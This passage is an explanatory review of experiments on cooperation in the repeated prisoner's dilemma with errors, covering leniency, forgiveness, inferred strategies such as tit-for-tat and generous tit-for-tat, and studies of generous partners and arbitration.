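| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The fourth column measures what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency, which is how often a player cooperated right after the other player's first defection, when both had always cooperated before it. The paper gives two figures for the lowest ratio. The last column measures forgiveness, which is the share of players who returned to cooperation, among those who had begun by cooperating, later suffered a defection and just defected themselves.

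Cooperation rose most between benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 1.5 and 2, where the theory of reactive strategies predicts a change. A player can make cooperation worthwhile only if δ(1 − 2ε) is greater than c/b. In this experiment δ(1 − 2ε) is 0.656, so b/c must be above about 1.52. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium. The experiment cannot locate the threshold precisely, because it tested no ratios between 1.5 and 2.

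A criterion that works well in games without errors was less successful here. It predicts cooperation when TFT earns more than ALLD against a partner equally likely to use either. With an error rate of 1/8, TFT meets this criterion at ratios of 2.5 and 4 but not at 2. Yet people were about as likely to open with cooperation at 2 as at 2.5, and overall cooperation differed less between these two ratios than between 1.5 and 2.

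People were also much more lenient when errors were possible. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, they let a first defection pass in 42% of cases without errors, 66% at an error rate of 1/8, and 77% at a rate of 1/16. In a questionnaire, many said they had kept cooperating because they assumed the defection was an error. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that leniency and forgiveness were both somewhat higher at the lower error rate, though the difference in forgiveness was not statistically significant.

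### Inferring strategies from choices

Fudenberg and colleagues had to infer participants' strategies from their moves. They started with 20 candidate strategies, some from the theoretical literature and some based on participants' own descriptions of how they had played. For each candidate, they calculated how likely a person's choices would be if that person used the strategy throughout the last four games but occasionally slipped when choosing a move. They then found the mix of strategies that made the whole group's choices most likely.

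In tests on simulated players, the method estimated the share using each strategy accurately, though it could miss strategies used by fewer than 5%. It fit real players less closely. At an error rate of 1/8, the estimates imply that people departed from the strategies attributed to them in 9% to 12% of choices, in addition to the errors the computer introduced.

These are the estimated shares of the main strategies at that error rate:

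| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| TFT | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 0% | 17% | 20% |
| Two tits for two tats | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Grim after three rounds with a defection | 6% | 28% | 24% | 11% |
| All lenient strategies | 18% | 62% | 60% | 63% |

Two tits for two tats answers two consecutive defections with two of its own. The lenient version of Grim in the table waits for three consecutive rounds in which either player defects and then defects forever, so a lenient strategy is not always forgiving. Strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues class as forgiving made up 29% of the total at a ratio of 2 and 57% at a ratio of 4.

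No one appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift at this error rate, although it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4. Against the estimated mix of players at that ratio, it would have earned about 15% less than tit-for-two-tats, the most successful strategy people used. TFT would have earned only 2% less. The games lasted about eight rounds, so the experiment is a much milder test of TFT than an endless game.

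ALLD remained common at a ratio of 4, although it earned 29% less than tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that its users had not learned that cooperating would earn them more. In this treatment, 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of rounds throughout the session, so they had little chance to see how others would respond to cooperation. The observed mix of strategies was not an equilibrium. Players who alternate between cooperation and defection can exploit tit-for-two-tats, and a version of it that opened with a defection would have earned slightly more, but no one seems to have used that version.

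All 20 candidates were deterministic, so the list left out GTFT. In simulations, the method classified GTFT players as playing tit-for-three-tats, which defects only after three defections in a row. This matters most at an error rate of 1/16, where an estimated 42% of participants used that strategy. When Fudenberg and colleagues added randomised strategies to the list, the results suggested that most of the leniency came from longer memory rather than random forgiveness. They describe this as a first step, because the best way to test for randomised strategies was still unclear.

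Cooperation at the lower ratios does not prove that players remembered more than one round. Fudenberg and colleagues write that cooperative equilibria at ratios of 2 and 2.5 require players to remember at least two rounds, but this applies only to deterministic strategies. By the formula for the forgiveness limit, GTFT, which requires remembering only one move, is also an equilibrium if it forgives 24% of defections at a ratio of 2, or 39% at 2.5.

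People's choices provide stronger evidence for longer memory. Their choices depended on the partner's move two rounds earlier, even after Fudenberg and colleagues controlled for both players' moves in the last round and each person's general tendency to cooperate. Players using GTFT or any other memory-one strategy would not show this pattern. The effect was not significant in the game without errors.

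People may look further back mainly to work out what the other player intended. *It's the Thought That Counts* used the same continuation probability and error rate, but showed some participants their partner's intended move as well as the actual one. These participants cooperated about as much as people do without errors. Most responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies with shorter memories. Some also considered outcomes. When cooperation brought high returns, they sometimes forgave an attempted defection that accidentally became cooperation, and when returns were low, they sometimes punished accidental defections.

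Leniency also does not seem to be simple kindness. At the end of the original experiment, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger who could not respond. Those who gave more were no more likely to leave a first defection unpunished.

### Do people resemble GTFT or win-stay, lose-shift?

An earlier experiment by Wedekind and Milinski (1996) suggested that many people use something like win-stay, lose-shift. *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compared people's behaviour with that strategy and with GTFT. The participants were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who did not know the theory and played for money, according to *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, a chapter of the online textbook Frozen Evolution.

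GTFT and win-stay, lose-shift differ most clearly after a player has defected against a cooperator. A GTFT player then cooperates, while a win-stay, lose-shift player defects again. One group of students almost always cooperated at this point, and another, about twice as large, almost always defected. In theory, win-stay, lose-shift does better when players move simultaneously and GTFT does better when they take turns, but the students kept to the same style in both versions.

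Defecting again after exploiting someone does not identify win-stay, lose-shift by itself, because Grim and ALLD players do the same:

| Last round | GTFT | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player defected, partner cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Both defected | Sometimes cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Behavior after mutual defection is therefore the more important test, and accounts of the experiment disagree about it. Frozen Evolution reports that each group almost always followed its strategy in the other situations too. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the students rarely cooperated after mutual defection, and conclude that some form of Grim fits the data better. In their own experiment, they found no win-stay, lose-shift players at an error rate of 1/8. This supports their reading, though the game and participants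 were different.

The Bern students also played without deliberately introduced errors, so their choices show how people respond to intended defections, not how they repair mistakes. According to the textbook, their strategies were more complicated than either rule, drew on several past rounds and earned more. The use of several past rounds agrees with the later evidence for longer memory.

### How people respond to a generous partner

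The experiments above show which strategies people choose. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) fixed the partner's strategy and measured how much people cooperated with it. In each of 53 rounds, a participant had ten coins and decided how many to give the partner. Each coin was worth half a guilder to its original owner and one guilder to the other player, so the benefit of giving was twice the cost.

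The partner was a computer program, though participants were led to think it was another person. It opened by giving six coins. A strict version then gave as many coins as it had last received, as TFT would. A generous version gave one more, up to the maximum of ten. In the conditions with noise, the computer removed two coins from a gift every sixth round, eight times in total. It did this to the participant's gifts, to the partner's, or to each in turn. Participants knew such changes could happen, but not when the partner's gift had been changed.

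The table gives the average number of coins that the 184 participants in the final analysis meant to give:

| Partner | No noise | Noise in both players' gifts | Noise in participant's gifts | Noise in partner's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Generous | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Van Lange and colleagues found that noise greatly reduced cooperation with the strict partner but had no significant effect on cooperation with the generous one. Without noise, the strict partner received slightly more cooperation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

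Copying explains part of the result. If a participant returns what the partner last gave, a loss of two coins never disappears with a strict partner, but passes back and forth like a mistaken defection between two TFT players. A generous partner adds a coin each time they receive a reduced gift, so gifts return to their previous level within four rounds.

Judging by these averages, the generous partner also earned roughly 0.2 to 0.4 guilders more per round than the strict one in the three noisy conditions, even after the cost of the extra coins. Participants rated the generous partner as kinder and less selfish, and noise damaged its reputation less.

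Unlike a reversed move, this noise only made gifts smaller, took away part of a gift instead of turning cooperation into defection, and came at regular intervals. The generous rule differs from GTFT because it adds a small amount every time instead of forgiving at random. Because both partners followed fixed programs, the experiment shows that people respond well to generosity under noise, but not that they would choose to be generous. Some real players might also have learned to exploit the extra coin.

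Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, ran two further studies with a parcel delivery game. One compared TFT with partners who always or never cooperated, and the other compared it with a generous partner and a stingy one, who gave slightly less than they received. Noise, which again only made outcomes worse than intended, reduced both cooperation and trust. The reductions were smaller when the partner was generous or always cooperated than when the partner used TFT. Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity helps partly by building trust, which makes people more willing to see the next bad outcome as an accident.

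### When players are unsure what happened

Other experiments add noise to players' information rather than their moves, which is closer to perception errors than to execution errors. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, added noise to payoffs, so that players could misjudge what the other had done. This reduced cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, gave players noisy signals of each other's moves and made the correlation between the signals depend on those moves. In theory, players can use this correlation to sustain cooperation.

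Contrite TFT fails in such cases because the players disagree about who is at fault. A third party could restore agreement. Lenfesty, Mathew and colleagues (2024) let people call on an arbitrator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors, in which one player moved after the other. An accurate arbitrator can correct misunderstandings. Even an inaccurate one gives both players the same public verdict, so they know what to expect from each other. Players who used arbitration had the highest average payoffs.
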